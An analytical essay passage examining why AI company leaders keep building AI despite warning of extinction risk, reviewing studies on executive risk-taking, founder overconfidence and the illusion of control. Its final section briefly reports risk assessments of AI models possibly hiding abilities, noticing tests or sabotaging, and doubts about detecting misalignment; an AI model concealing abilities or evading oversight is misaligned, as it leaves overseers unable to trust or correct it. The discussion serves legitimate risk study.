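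Shareholders' interests can also differ from everyone else's. When a bank runs mostly on borrowed money, its shareholders collect the profits if a risky bet succeeds, but lenders and public deposit insurance bear much of the loss if it fails. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite research suggesting that tying a chief executive's wealth more closely to the share price could therefore make the financial system less safe. Similarly, a large shareholding gives an AI leader a reason to avoid losses to investors, but those losses would be a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe.

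### Do people who accept danger in private run riskier companies?

Losing money is a much milder threat than dying. To find chief executives who accept a real chance of death, Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, searched the official register of American pilots for the heads of large listed companies. They used birth dates and addresses to rule out people who only shared an executive's name. Their sample included 179 pilots and 2,931 non-pilots who ran companies between 1992 and 2009.

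Private flying causes 21.5 deaths per million hours, more than thirty times the rate for driving. At roughly the flying rate, someone who flies 100 hours a year for fifty years has about a 10% chance of a fatal crash, which is the low end of Amodei's range for AI. Some executives evidently accept a personal risk of about this size for a hobby, though they spread it over a lifetime and can stop at any point. Only about 6% of the executives in the sample were pilots.

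The pilots' companies had more volatile share prices, even after Cain and McKeon allowed for company size, debt, industry and the way the chief executive's pay rewarded risk. Their volatility was about 3 percentage points higher, against an average of 39%. Pilots' companies also carried more debt, by 2.5% of their assets, or 11.4% more than the median company. Their odds of buying another company in a given year were about a third higher. Acquisitions usually made a company's share price steadier, but those by pilots tended to make it more volatile.

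Working far from an airport probably doesn't explain why these executives flew, since only 8 of their 170 companies had headquarters in a place that could count as rural, and half of the pilots lacked the qualification needed for typical business trips. Boards that want a bolder strategy may also hire bolder people, which is harder to rule out. Cain and McKeon found the same pattern when they compared pilots with other chief executives of the same company, but a board can change its chief executive and its strategy at the same time.

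A taste for danger also doesn't imply bad judgement. Cain and McKeon found no evidence that the pilots' acquisitions destroyed value, and among companies whose shares were cheap relative to their assets, investors reacted better to deals by pilots. Shareholders can benefit from a bold chief executive because they can spread their money over many companies and survive the failure of one. Humanity can't spread its risk like this, so a temperament that suits a listed company may be wrong for decisions that risk extinction.

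Past experience of danger also seems to matter, but it can make people more willing to take risks. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) studied chief executives who had lived through natural disasters early in life. They found that those who experienced fatal disasters without extremely bad consequences ran more aggressive companies, while those who had seen such consequences ran more cautious ones. The pattern appeared in borrowing, cash reserves and acquisitions.

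A natural interpretation is that people who come through a danger unharmed learn to fear it less. The evidence for this is indirect, because a child might barely have noticed some of the mild events, which Lundquist College of Business' *Building the Risk-Loving CEO* describes as those with less than $10,000 of property damage and no more than one death. If the interpretation is right, AI leaders who have released many models without catastrophe may feel safer than they should. Häggström notes that no AI model released by August 2025 had caused a society-scale disaster, but thinks this was mostly because none was yet capable enough. These leaders also can't draw on the kind of experience that made some executives cautious, because nobody has lived through an extinction.

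### The chief executive who died in his own submersible

Stockton Rush ran OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. He designed its submersible, the Titan, and was piloting it in June 2023 when it imploded and killed all five people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of the official inquiry.

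The investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush ignored repeated warnings that the vessel was dangerous. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that the Titan never had an independent review, which is standard practice for such vessels. It also reports that when money ran short in 2023, OceanGate stored the Titan outdoors over the Canadian winter, and temperature changes weakened the hull. According to gCaptain, the Coast Guard also found that the company had exploited gaps and confusion in the rules. If Rush had survived, he would probably have faced criminal charges.

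Rush's own life depended on the Titan's hull, but he still did not heed the warnings. The parallels with AI include pressure for money, weak outside checks and a leader who would suffer from his own mistake. But the Titan's passengers chose to board, and engineers already knew how to test a deep-sea vessel, whereas nobody has an established test for whether a superintelligence is safe. The largest difference is that Amodei and Musk give warnings themselves, while Rush dismissed other people's. His death is good evidence that a person can disregard a danger to his own life, but it does much less to explain why someone would announce the danger and carry on.

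Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that inventors harm themselves often enough that the behaviour of AI companies is not very unusual, and they give older examples. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley insisted that the lead he worked with was safe, but it poisoned him. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy and made himself ill with mercury.

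People remember these cases, and the Titan, because they ended badly. Nobody keeps a list of inventors who gave up a dangerous design out of fear, or of designers who decided not to dive in their own submersibles. The examples therefore show that personal danger sometimes fails to deter people, but not how often. The bank and pilot studies are more useful here because they also cover banks that did well and executives who never flew.

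### When the danger extended to everyone

Two decisions from the early nuclear age resemble the AI case more closely, because the people who made them thought the whole world might be at stake. Writers on AI chose these decisions for that reason, so they, like the inventors, are not a fair sample.

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, they generally thought this very unlikely, but the stakes were so high that three physicists took a closer look. They concluded in their report that ignition was unlikely, but wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a good experimental basis made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström sees the same pattern in how OpenAI released GPT-4 while calling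 for further research.

This account simplifies the order of events. The report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, so its last sentence doesn't establish what the project's leaders had read before the test. It does show that some of the physicists wanted more certainty even after a bomb had gone off and left the atmosphere intact.

The scientists would have died along with everyone else, and the public had no say, much as with AI. But the scientists could use physics to calculate whether such a reaction could keep itself going, and they concluded that it almost certainly couldn't. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, and the safe release of one model is only weak evidence that a more capable one will be safe. The scientists in 1945 therefore accepted a shared danger that they believed was tiny, which makes their decision a better parallel for Altman,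 who now calls the odds of disaster "very low", than for Amodei.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is closer to Amodei's case because the estimated risk was large. After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade that could have led to war. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at between one in three and even. Like many p(doom) estimates, this was a rough personal guess about a loosely defined event, and a war would not necessarily have meant human extinction. Still, if Sorensen's recollection is accurate, Kennedy knowingly accepted a risk that he shared and that was higher than the top of Amodei's range.

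In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to explain why AI companies might take risks in which everyone could lose. They write that the US and Soviet governments were willing to approach nuclear war to gain a strategic advantage, and that a drive for dominance could lead AI developers to endanger humanity unintentionally. They also cite commercial pressure, national security and motivated reasoning as causes.

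The comparison leaves out an important difference. Kennedy was responding to missiles already in Cuba, and he thought leaving them there would also be dangerous. A company that builds a more powerful AI is adding to the danger itself. Its leader may reply that his rivals' models, like the missiles, are a threat that will exist whatever he does, but his case depends on whether that is true.

The crisis is also evidence that sharing a danger can restrain people. Within two weeks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Fear of a war that neither country could expect to survive intact did not prevent the crisis, but it very probably helped end it. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how peace between two nuclear powers can be stable when each knows that attacking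 could lead to its own destruction.

That kind of restraint is harder to achieve with AI. In 1962 only two governments had to agree, and neither doubted that nuclear weapons would kill people. Several companies would have to refrain from building superintelligence, and experts still disagree about whether it would be dangerous at all. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had a fair idea of which orders would start a war, while an AI leader doesn't know which model, if any, would be fatal.

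## Are founders more overconfident than other people?

A leader who doesn't know which model might be fatal has to rely on his own judgement, and founders have a reputation for overestimating their own chances. Overconfidence could explain the AI leaders' conduct even if they are sincere, because a person can believe that AI might kill everyone and also believe, wrongly, that his own company won't be the one to do it.

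There is good evidence that new business owners overestimate their prospects. It is less clear that they are more overconfident than other people, and even less clear that overconfidence about a business would extend to judgments about extinction risk.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different mistakes. Overestimation is thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a woman opens a bakery expecting to sell 300 loaves a day and sells 200. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when she believes her bakery is the best of the town's ten and it is really the fifth. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right, as when she was 90% sure of selling between 290 and 310 loaves. It doesn't require optimism, since a pessimistic baker who was 90% sure of selling between 90 and 110 would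 have been just as overprecise.

These mistakes would have different effects in an AI company. A leader who overestimates himself thinks his safety work is more effective than it is. A leader who overplaces himself wrongly thinks his company is safer than its rivals, so he sees a nonexistent saviour premium in going first. An overprecise leader treats a rough guess about the danger as a measurement. The published estimates of p(doom) show little sign of overprecision, since Legg's ran from 5% to 50% and Amodei has usually given a range.

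### What new business owners expect

In the spring of 1985, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg asked 2,994 people who had recently become business owners to rate their business's odds of success, from 0 to 10 chances in 10. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), they report that 81% answered 7 or higher and 33% answered 10, meaning certain success. Only 39% answered 7 or higher for "any business like yours". The average answer was 8.1 for the owner's own business and 5.9 for similar ones. Sixty-eight percent gave their own business better odds than similar ones, and 5% gave it worse odds.

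Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. These figures overstate failure because they include businesses sold at a profit. The survey also let each owner decide what counted as success. The gap between the owners' answers about themselves and about their peers is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the businesses turned out. A large group of owners can't all have better odds than businesses like theirs. The typical owner had already lasted a year, so the group may have been somewhat stronger than average, but it would have to be much stronger to justify a gap of more than two points.

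The owners' optimism also had little to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine things that earlier research had linked to success, including education, starting capital and experience of owning a business. Together these explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves.

Like the bank chiefs before 2008, these owners had a lot to lose. Half had put at least $20,000 into the business, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. Cooper and colleagues had expected the large stakes to encourage a careful assessment. They suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it, to themselves as well as to others. If so, the survey measured how owners felt about a decision they had already made, and it is weaker evidence about why they made it.

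### Do other people make the same mistakes?

Cooper and colleagues surveyed only business owners, so their results can't show that founders are more overconfident than other people. Most people think they are better than average at many ordinary things.

Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007), in *I think I can, I think I can*, used population surveys from 18 countries to find out what distinguishes people who start businesses. Across all the countries, the factor most strongly linked to starting a business was a person's belief that they had the necessary skills, knowledge and ability. That belief may often be correct, but new businesses tended to have worse survival chances in countries where people were more confident, as one would expect if some of the confidence was misplaced. However, countries also differ in many other ways that affect whether businesses survive.

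*Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) offers a more direct comparison. It followed nearly 1,000 small firms in Utah for over a year. Owners who received no help with their forecasts overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5% on average, which compounds to 80% over a year. Large firms in a separate survey didn't overestimate on average. The Utah owners also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain their growth, and these were 21 percentage points too narrow. Chief financial officers of major corporations did worse on this measure in another study, giving ranges that were 27.7 points too narrow.

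Founders therefore seem more prone than corporate managers to overestimation, but not to overprecision. It isn't clear which group the AI leaders resemble more. They are founders, but the frontier AI companies are among the most valuable businesses in the world, while the typical firm in Utah had two employees.

Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of 62 studies, *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, because earlier studies had contradicted one another. They found that the effects of overestimation, overplacement and overprecision varied across the stages of building a business. Saying only that founders are overconfident therefore leaves out which kind of overconfidence they show and when.

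*Entrepreneurs* (Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez, 2024), a more recent review, also distinguishes overconfidence from optimism, which it defines as a fairly stable tendency to expect good outcomes of every kind. According to the review, it is unclear which of the two the surveys have measured. It cites a finding that American founders put their odds of reaching $10 million in sales at five times what the data justify, a result that either trait could produce.

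A general optimist would underrate the danger from everyone's AI, whereas someone who only overrates his own skill would see his rivals' AI as dangerous and his own as fairly safe. Leaders who warn the public about extinction don't sound like general optimists, so if they are making a mistake, it is more likely to be about their own skill.

Confidence may also have less to do with founding a company than it seems. Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chinese entrepreneurs were more eager than a comparison group to enter contests that depended on their skill, but didn't consistently overestimate how well they would do. They may have just liked competing. People also tend to choose work whose prospects they rate highly, so founders would look optimistic as a group even if nobody was biased. The Cambridge researcher Sean O hEigeartaigh suggested to Fortune (2025) that this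 is why AI companies attract people with high hopes for current techniques.

### An experiment on betting on one's own skill

Statistics on failed businesses can't easily show whether overconfidence caused the failures. A founder might have taken a sensible gamble with a small chance of a huge prize, or might have planned to make a quick profit and leave. To separate these possibilities, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo built a small artificial market in the laboratory and published the results in 1999. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, who later repeated the experiment, describe how it works:

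1. Between 12 and 16 players each start a round with $10. They learn how many places the market has, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8.
2. All the players decide at the same moment whether to enter. Anyone who stays out keeps the $10.
3. The experimenters rank the entrants. In half of the rounds they do so by chance, and in the other half by score on a set of puzzles or a trivia quiz, which the players take only after making all their choices.
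4. Entrants who rank high enough to get a place share $50, and better ranks earn more. With two places, the top entrant gets $33 and the next gets $17. Every other entrant loses $10.

If *E* players enter a market with *c* places, and *E* is at least as large as *c*, their total profit in dollars is 50 − 10(*E* − *c*). The total is zero when entrants outnumber places by five, and each further entrant costs the group another $10. Every player makes choices under both kinds of ranking. Someone who loves risk should enter often under both, so a taste for gambling can't explain a difference between them.

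Camerer and Lovallo found that entrants earned a combined $16.87 in the average round when chance decided their ranking, but lost a combined $1.56 when skill decided it. The difference is equivalent to nearly two extra entrants per round.

Players entered even when they expected the other entrants to lose money, so they must have believed that they themselves would do better. Camerer and Lovallo could infer what players expected because they had paid them for correctly forecasting the number of entrants. They concluded that underestimating this number was not the main reason players entered too often.

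In some sessions, the invitation told people that their skill would affect their earnings, so those who came presumably thought they were good at trivia. The gap in profit between chance and skill rounds was about $27 in these sessions, compared with about $9 in the ordinary ones. The volunteers compared themselves with people in general and forgot that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect.

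The same thing could happen in AI. A researcher who is much better than most of his profession might start a company expecting to win, forgetting that his rivals' founders also stood out from the profession. He would overestimate his chance of winning the race, but this mistake wouldn't lead him to underestimate the chance that winning is fatal.

The experiment has also not replicated well. Most of the original sessions had only male players, so Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand. Average profit was $29.27 when chance determined the rankings and $26.15 when skill did. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.193). When they left out two sessions whose rounds were hard to compare, they found weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.084). Saying in the invitation that skill mattered made people enter less often overall, because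 the women who came entered less. This was sensible, since they did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events. In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka replaced the quiz with adding up numbers, which men and women did equally well, and found no effect of skill-based ranking.

The men in the replication responded to skill-based ranking no more strongly than the women did, so there was no sign of a male-only effect that would still be relevant to Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk. The experiment therefore clearly shows how overplacement could crowd a market, but it is fairly weak evidence that this usually happens.

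### Easy tasks and hard ones

Nearly half of the owners in the 1985 survey worked in retail. Building a superintelligence is a very different task, which matters because people's confidence depends on how hard a task is.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people two quizzes of ten maths and logic puzzles, one easy and one hard. Each quiz had its own cash prize, and each person could then compete for one of the prizes or take a small lottery ticket instead. The better someone scored compared with others competing for the same prize, the better their chance of winning it.

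| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Average estimate of one's own score | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| How far people ranked themselves too high (+) or too low (−) against others, in points | +0.16 | −0.45 |
| Share of people who chose to compete on it | 64% | 21% |

On the hard quiz, people believed they had scored more than twice as much as they had, but they also tended to think that others had done better than them. On the easy quiz, people underestimated their own scores and tended to think they had done better than others. So many people entered the easy contest that 81 of its 103 entrants would have had higher expected winnings in the hard one.

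Cain and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people know more about their own performance than about a stranger's, so their guesses about strangers stay closer to a middling score. A person who found the quiz very hard might guess that he scored 1 and that someone else scored 2. After an easy quiz, he might give himself a 9 and the stranger an 8 without being vain.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits the same pattern. Cain and colleagues had 277 people rate how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, 118 in all. New firms appeared at a higher rate in industries that people rated as easy, such as food shops and restaurants, than in hard ones such as mining. This is only a correlation, and people may rate an industry as easy because they see so many newcomers in it.

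These findings are a reason not to apply the survey of shopkeepers to AI. Making a superintelligence safe is about as hard as a task can be, and Hubinger says that even Anthropic has no plan for controlling one. People facing such a hard task should tend to think that others would handle it better. Yet leaders who see a saviour premium in going first believe that they would handle it better than others.

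Cain and colleagues' answer is that people choose where to compete. Most of their participants ranked themselves below average on the hard quiz and avoided that contest. The 33 who entered it thought they had scored 5.3 on average and that other people had scored 5.1. Their real average was 2.3, against 1.9 for everybody. They were right to think they had done slightly better than others, but their average estimate of their own score was more than twice the real figure.

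In a quiz contest, only one's position relative to others matters. Cain and colleagues recall the old joke about two campers chased by a bear, each of whom only has to outrun the other. But a superintelligence that escaped control would harm the leaders of safer and less safe companies alike. The safest of five AI companies could still be far too dangerous, so overestimating one's own safety work is a bigger threat than overplacement, which is overrating it relative to competitors' work. People overestimate their performance most on hard tasks.

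Overestimation is nevertheless a poor explanation of why anyone starts an AI company. In these experiments, people's choice of contest depended on how they thought they compared with others, and overestimating their own score had no clear effect on that choice. Overestimation could more plausibly explain why a company already building powerful AI believes its precautions are good enough. Nobody has measured whether AI companies make this mistake, and its size can't be inferred from a ten-question quiz.

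### Learning from failure

The owner of a bakery that runs out of money and closes learns something from the failure, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. An AI leader who underrates that danger might therefore not find out until it was too late. This lack of feedback does not by itself show that AI leaders are even more overconfident than other founders.

Feedback doesn't seem to keep founders' confidence in check very well, so a lack of it may do little to make them more overconfident. The owners in Utah saw their actual revenue every month and still overestimated it. Even those whose firms were at least seven years old were typically 4% too high. Yang and colleagues found that owners misremembered their past forecasting errors, which the typical owner recalled as zero, and that reminding them of the real errors did not help. In an earlier experiment that Cain and colleagues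 describe, too many people were still entering easy contests after 12 rounds of full feedback.

Not knowing how often similar projects fail could be a bigger problem. According to one theory that Åstebro and colleagues discuss, people judge a venture by its own details and neglect the success rate of similar ventures, especially when it is hard to tell what causes success. Professional judges of inventions in Canada did this, giving estimates that were too extreme when an invention's prospects were especially unpredictable. Åstebro and colleagues expect founders of companies that use large language models to neglect success rates more than people who open restaurants do.

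This is a prediction about commercial success, and they don't test it on AI companies. The difficulty is worse for safety, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no record of how such attempts turn out. Careful and careless leaders alike would have to reason from the details of their own projects.

### How good are AI leaders at predicting AI?

Research on founders can't measure how overconfident a particular leader is, but AI leaders' forecasts can be compared with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd made this comparison for the 18 months up to October 2026. He concluded that company leaders had been too optimistic about the speed of progress, but "only a little". Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

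Almost everyone else made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof.

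Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts when it told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for doubting this prediction. By the autumn of 2026, Todd thought AI had arguably already surpassed human-level problem solving in mathematics.

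This record is evidence against the idea that AI leaders simply exaggerate everything. But Todd scored forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue, and accuracy there doesn't show good judgement about safety. A company sees within months whether its models are improving, and it can spend billions of dollars to make its own forecast come true. It has no comparable check on whether its methods would control a superintelligence.

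Even a small error of this kind could be serious in a safety plan. If a company expects to solve a safety problem in six months but needs 18, while its models improve on schedule, it must either hold back a model it has already built or release it without the solution. Being right about the speed of progress isn't reassuring either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought rapid progress more dangerous. Leaders who were right when critics accused them of hype may also take later critics less seriously, but this is a guess, and Todd's figures aren't evidence either way.

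### Optimism about dangers to oneself

Optimism bias is people's tendency to think they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as cancer, divorce or a car accident. Some AI safety researchers argue that it also applies to extinction. Releasing an AI that nobody could control would endanger its developers too, and people tend to underrate dangers to themselves. Developers might think their own system is safer than other people's, or they might accept that it could harm some people but assume the harm would never be drastic enough to reach them.

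The argument explains how a shared downside could fail to deter someone, but it goes beyond the evidence. Optimism bias is a belief about oneself compared with other people, and nobody can expect to fare better than others in a catastrophe that kills everyone. A leader who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or more is putting his own chance of dying in it just as high.

A leader can expect the worst of AI and still trust the version his own company is building. People tend to think they are less likely than others to get cancer or have a car accident, and he can think the same way about his company's AI compared with other companies'. The research on founders can't show whether any given leader is wrong to think so. But if the leaders of several companies each believe that theirs is the safest, at most one of them is right, and even his company may not be safe enough.

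## Do leaders see a risk they control where others see a gamble?

A founder can trust his own company's AI more than his rivals' only if he thinks safety depends on what the builder does. He would then see the danger as more like the risk of an operation, which a good surgeon can reduce, than the risk of a bet on dice. Whether he is mistaken depends on how much influence the builder has, whereas psychologists first studied the illusion of control in games where players had no influence over the outcome.

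### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would make this mistake when a game of chance had features normally found in games of skill, such as a competitor or a choice. In one experiment, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous.

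Her most famous experiment, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), used a lottery. Office workers paid $1 for a ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven of them chose their own card, and the experimenter handed a card to each of the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let the owners name their price. People who had chosen their ticket asked for more than $8 on average, and the others asked for about $2, although every ticket was equally likely to win.

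Langer took the higher price as a sign that choosers felt more likely to win. But people might also want more money for a ticket because they like the player on it, or because they would feel foolish if they sold one they had picked and it won. In 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. The statistician Andrew Gelman had already questioned how robust Langer's result was in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), citing four replication attempts from 1995.

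The wider literature is more favourable to her. Stefan and David (2013) found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75) in their meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person in a condition meant to produce the illusion would score higher than about 73% of the comparison group. This average covers many ways of producing the illusion, so it could be accurate even if choice alone has very little effect.

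Economists, who usually pay people according to their decisions, have found much less evidence of an illusion of control. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto compared two versions of a risky game, only one of which let players take control of how the uncertainty was resolved. They found no evidence of the illusion. The effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on the method, and it may not appear in every high-stakes decision.

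One explanation of how the illusion develops is particularly relevant to AI. Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control* describes experiments by Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo with an imaginary medical treatment. When people use a treatment often and most patients recover anyway, treatment and recovery frequently occur together, so people credit the treatment with recoveries it didn't cause. The number of these coincidences seems to matter more than whether people give the treatment themselves or only watch.

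AI companies apply safety training to nearly every model they release, and no model has yet caused a global catastrophe. That record would look the same whether or not the precautions worked, so it could make a useless precaution seem effective. For smaller harms, a company can compare a model's behaviour with and without its safeguards, but it can't do this for extinction.

### Why managers say they don't gamble

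People who run companies rarely face a pure lottery. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared how executives think about risk with the expected-value reasoning of decision theory. It found that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates and pay particular attention to critical performance targets. Managers also sharply distinguish gambling from taking risks. They see the odds of a gamble as fixed from outside, but believe that skill or information can reduce a risk. One head of a high-technology company said he hadn't gambled when he started it, because he had been confident that it would succeed.

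*Risk Taking*, Shapira's later survey of 700 managers, found a similar pattern. The managers imagined scenarios that included details of their own situations instead of estimating probabilities. Their willingness to take risks varied, but the need to stay in control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influenced them.

This could explain how a leader can give an alarming p(doom) and keep building. An outsider hears "10–25%" and imagines a bet that Amodei has decided to take. A manager of the kind March and Shapira describe would see the number as the size of a problem he intends to reduce. He might never feel that he had accepted a 10% chance of killing everyone, because he expects the chance to be lower by the time it matters. The explanation applies equally to the danger to himself and to others, since he expects to reduce both.

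Such managers may be right. Skill matters in business, and a manager who treated every risk as a lottery would do his job badly. But the research concerns ordinary corporate decisions, where, unlike with extinction, a manager can usually adjust a plan that starts to go wrong.

Power may strengthen the feeling of control. In *Illusory Control* (2009), Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues asked people to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power. They then offered a prize for predicting the roll of a die and let each person choose who would roll it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll the die themselves, compared with 58% of those who had recalled being in someone else's power. In another experiment, people playing a manager felt more control over outcomes beyond their reach than people playing a subordinate did.

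Rolling a die has no downside, so some people may have done it just for fun. Remembering a moment of power is also a poor substitute for running a large company, and similar methods have produced mixed results. An earlier report claimed that making people feel powerful improved their golf and darts, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found little or no effect. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the finding about control, though it doesn't refute it, because the two effects are different.

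### An experiment on beating the odds

A lottery is a poor model of AI development because skill can't improve the odds of winning a lottery. Renerte, Hausfeld and Twardawski compared investments that depend on luck with investments that depend on ability in *Gender, overconfidence, and optimal group composition for investment decisions*. Participants received 50 units of money in each of ten situations and decided how much to invest, first alone and then in pairs that had to agree.

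Investing more raised the possible prize but made it less likely. In one situation, investing 10 units gave an 80% chance of finishing with 60 and a 20% chance of finishing with 40, for an average of 56. Investing 25 units gave an even chance of 75 or 25, for an average of 50, which was no better than investing nothing. In half of the situations, chance decided who got the prize, and in the other half the investor had to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers took the questions from a German television quiz and matched their difficulty to the odds, so an investment with an 80% chance of success came with a question that 80% of a large audience had answered correctly.

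Pairs with more overconfident members overinvested when they could beat the odds by answering a question, and the effect was weaker when the odds were fixed. Pairs with more men showed the same pattern, although gender and overconfidence were not strongly related in this sample. Participants who faced the ability-based situations first also overinvested more on average, which suggests that thinking about skill can influence later decisions.

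Someone who knows opera has good reason to bet more on a question about opera than the audience's success rate would justify. But the overinvestment here looks like a mistake, because it came from overconfident participants. On a separate quiz, they had been surer of their answers than they should have been, given how many they got right.

This is closer to the AI case than Langer's lottery, because success depends partly on the person making the decision. It suggests that overconfident people are most likely to take excessive risks when they can see the odds as depending on their own ability. But the participants risked only small sums, and they quickly found out whether they were right, which an AI leader can't do.

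### Amodei's case against the dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison with gambling. He recalls people imagining that building AI meant rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so the question for him was how to build AI as well as whether to.

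Amodei argues that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The risk of humans losing control of a model, in his view, depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI could help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He accepts that the risks will never be zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

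Safety work affects how AI systems behave, and a careless company could clearly make a disaster more likely, so it would be a mistake to treat leaders' sense of control as an illusion like that of Langer's office workers, who could do nothing to affect the lottery draw. If anything, the leaders' view is more accurate than one that treats the risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

The essay doesn't contradict Amodei's p(doom) of 10–25% either. Suppose he thought the risk was 1% if everyone made the right choices and 40% if they didn't. If he considered the two cases equally likely, his overall estimate would be about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a person can consistently believe both that the danger is high and that people could make it very low. Most of his worry would then be about whether people will make the right choices.

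Many of those people don't work for him. If five companies contributed equally to the total risk and one of them made its models perfectly safe, four-fifths of the risk would remain. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals come under pressure to copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

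In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees "important truth" in Amodei's position. He agrees that developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, aside from economic and social effects. But he objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for what comes next. He adds that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

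In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes the disagreement to different views of how hard the problems are. Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its approach, while those who think they are much harder than that see a grim outlook whichever company is ahead. They can still agree completely about how hard Anthropic works and how much it cares.

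Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A leader with an illusion of control could sincerely make the same promise and never act on it, because he would be unlikely to notice that he lacked control. A commitment to stop at a threshold chosen in advance would protect better against this. But Mowshowitz discusses the criticism that Anthropic, in its revised safety policy, gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

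### How much control do AI companies have?

The most useful evidence about how much control leaders really have concerns the models and the people supervising them, since the leaders' psychology can't show it.

Anthropic publishes detailed assessments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting in misaligned ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (Anthropic, August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The company also listed ways it might be wrong. Models might be hiding greater abilities, or noticing tests more often, than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

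METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

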